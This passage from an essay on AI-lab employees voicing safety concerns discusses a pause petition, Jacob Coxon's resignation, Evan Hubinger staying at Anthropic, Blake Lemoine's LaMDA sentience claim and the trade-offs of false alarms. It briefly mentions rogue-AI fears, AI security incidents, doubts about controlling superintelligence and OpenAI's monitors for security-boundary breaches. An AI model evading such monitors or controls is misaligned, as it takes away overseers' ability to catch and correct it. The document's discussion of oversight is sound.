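The US government was unreceptive to slowing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that "we can't pause" because China would not. His objection is a strong argument against an American pause, but a weaker one against the petition, whose signers wanted an international effort because they did not expect anyone to slow down alone.

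It is fairly safe for an employee to sign a statement alongside the company's leaders, but that safety covers only the general opinion in the statement. An engineer who signed in July and told a manager in August that a particular test was unsafe would be raising that concern alone. After OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang that autumn, for disputed reasons, she wrote that the message to staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next", NPR reported.

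The petition also contained no information a manager could check. More than a thousand people agreed on a general danger but did not identify a model, a failed test or a missing safeguard. Project Maven's critics objected to one contract, so everyone could see whether Google had met their demand.

### Quitting Anthropic or staying to argue

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of work on AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *A gamble with our lives* (Hajdari, 2026). He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build systems that could improve themselves. NPR reported that the Hugging Face hack contributed to his decision, although it was a rival's accident.

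The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever among the insiders who gave this warning before Coxon. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no company had solved the problem of controlling AI well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer.

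Still, Coxon drew an unusually strong response. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that US lawmakers called for new rules after he went public, and *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted one House Democrat urging Congress to "act with urgency." The News International credited his resignation with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one bill. According to Hajdari, however, the push in Congress to ban superintelligent AI was already under way when Coxon left, so he may have drawn attention to it but didn't start it.

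That same week, Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting. Siddiqui linked the change of tone to resignations, security incidents and warnings from former researchers. With so many causes, nobody can say how much one resignation contributed.

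Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, later asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October, alongside representatives of large AI companies, as the council considered a package of AI bills (The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026)). Such an invitation gives a former employee a chance to put a warning on the public record, but it does not by itself show that the testimony changed a bill.

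Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, stayed at the company but publicly agreed with Coxon about how seriously insiders took the danger. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence.

Coxon left before his equity vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of exaggerating AI's power for personal gain. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he can no longer read new test results or object at a launch meeting. Hubinger, who still works there, can do both, though a sceptic might doubt his independence because the company pays him.

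The two also helped each other. Anthropic could not easily portray Coxon as a crank when one of its own research leaders agreed with him, and Hubinger's post might have drawn little attention without the resignation. The economist Albert Hirschman called these choices exit and voice in 1970. He argued that managers listen more to people who might leave, but that an organisation loses its best critics if the most concerned members leave first.

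Staying is usually the better choice at first for an employee who finds a specific fault, because they can help colleagues reproduce and fix it. Leaving makes more sense when they object to the company's whole direction, or when managers have already refused to act. An engineer who resigns over a faulty test before telling anyone may leave the fault in place.

### Blake Lemoine and the false alarm

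In 2021, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began testing LaMDA, a Google chatbot, for discriminatory language. His conversations with it convinced him that it was sentient, with feelings and experiences of its own. In April 2022 he gave executives a document arguing this. Google's specialists reviewed it and told him that the evidence did not support his claim.

Lemoine invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and took his concerns outside the company. Google put him on paid leave in June for breaking its confidentiality rules. He then told his story in *The Washington Post*, and Google dismissed him in July. It called his claim "wholly unfounded" and said it had spent months trying to clarify the matter with him.

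Most experts agreed with Google. Lemoine's main evidence was what LaMDA wrote about itself, and a model trained on human writing could produce moving sentences about its feelings whether or not it had any. But there is no accepted test for sentience, so nobody could disprove his claim the way an engineer can disprove a claim about a software fault. The general question has since become more respectable, and in 2025 Anthropic announced a research programme on the welfare of AI models.

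He noticed something during his assigned work, wrote down his reasons and took them to people who could act, all of which a company should want. Google appears to have given him a real answer. It dismissed him after he disclosed confidential material, which is a separate matter from whether he was mistaken.

False alarms cause problems. Specialists have to stop other work to investigate, a launch may slip, and colleagues may take the next warning less seriously. Public false alarms can also harm people who did nothing wrong and mislead legislators about which risks are urgent. A more careful researcher with better evidence about sentience might have hesitated to mention it after seeing Lemoine ridiculed.

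A company can't eliminate false alarms without missing some real faults, because harmless oddities and real faults often look alike at first. Suppose engineers at one company see 200 harmless oddities and ten real faults a year, and score each by how alarming it looks. The real faults score two standard deviations higher on average. If the engineers report everything that scores more than one standard deviation above the average harmless oddity, they will raise about 32 false alarms a year and catch about eight of the ten faults. If they raise the threshold to three standard deviations, they will raise a false alarm only about once in four years, but miss about eight of the ten faults each year.

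These numbers are invented, but the trade-off applies wherever the evidence is uncertain. If a company's reporting channel never receives a mistaken concern, it may be because nothing odd happens there or because managers settle every doubt informally. But if the company is constantly testing new models, employees are more likely waiting until they feel certain, and they will not become certain of some real faults in time.

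How readily a company should check a report depends on the cost of checking and the cost of missing a real fault. If a check costs $20,000 and a missed fault costs $5 million, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 0.4%, even though about 249 of every 250 reports at that level would be false. If the check would delay a major launch, the company can reasonably ask for stronger evidence first. A partly mistaken report can also be useful, as Jones's complaints about Microsoft's image generator were.

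OpenAI already tolerates false alarms from its automated monitors. When a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It sets no such deadline for responding to an employee who reports a safety concern.
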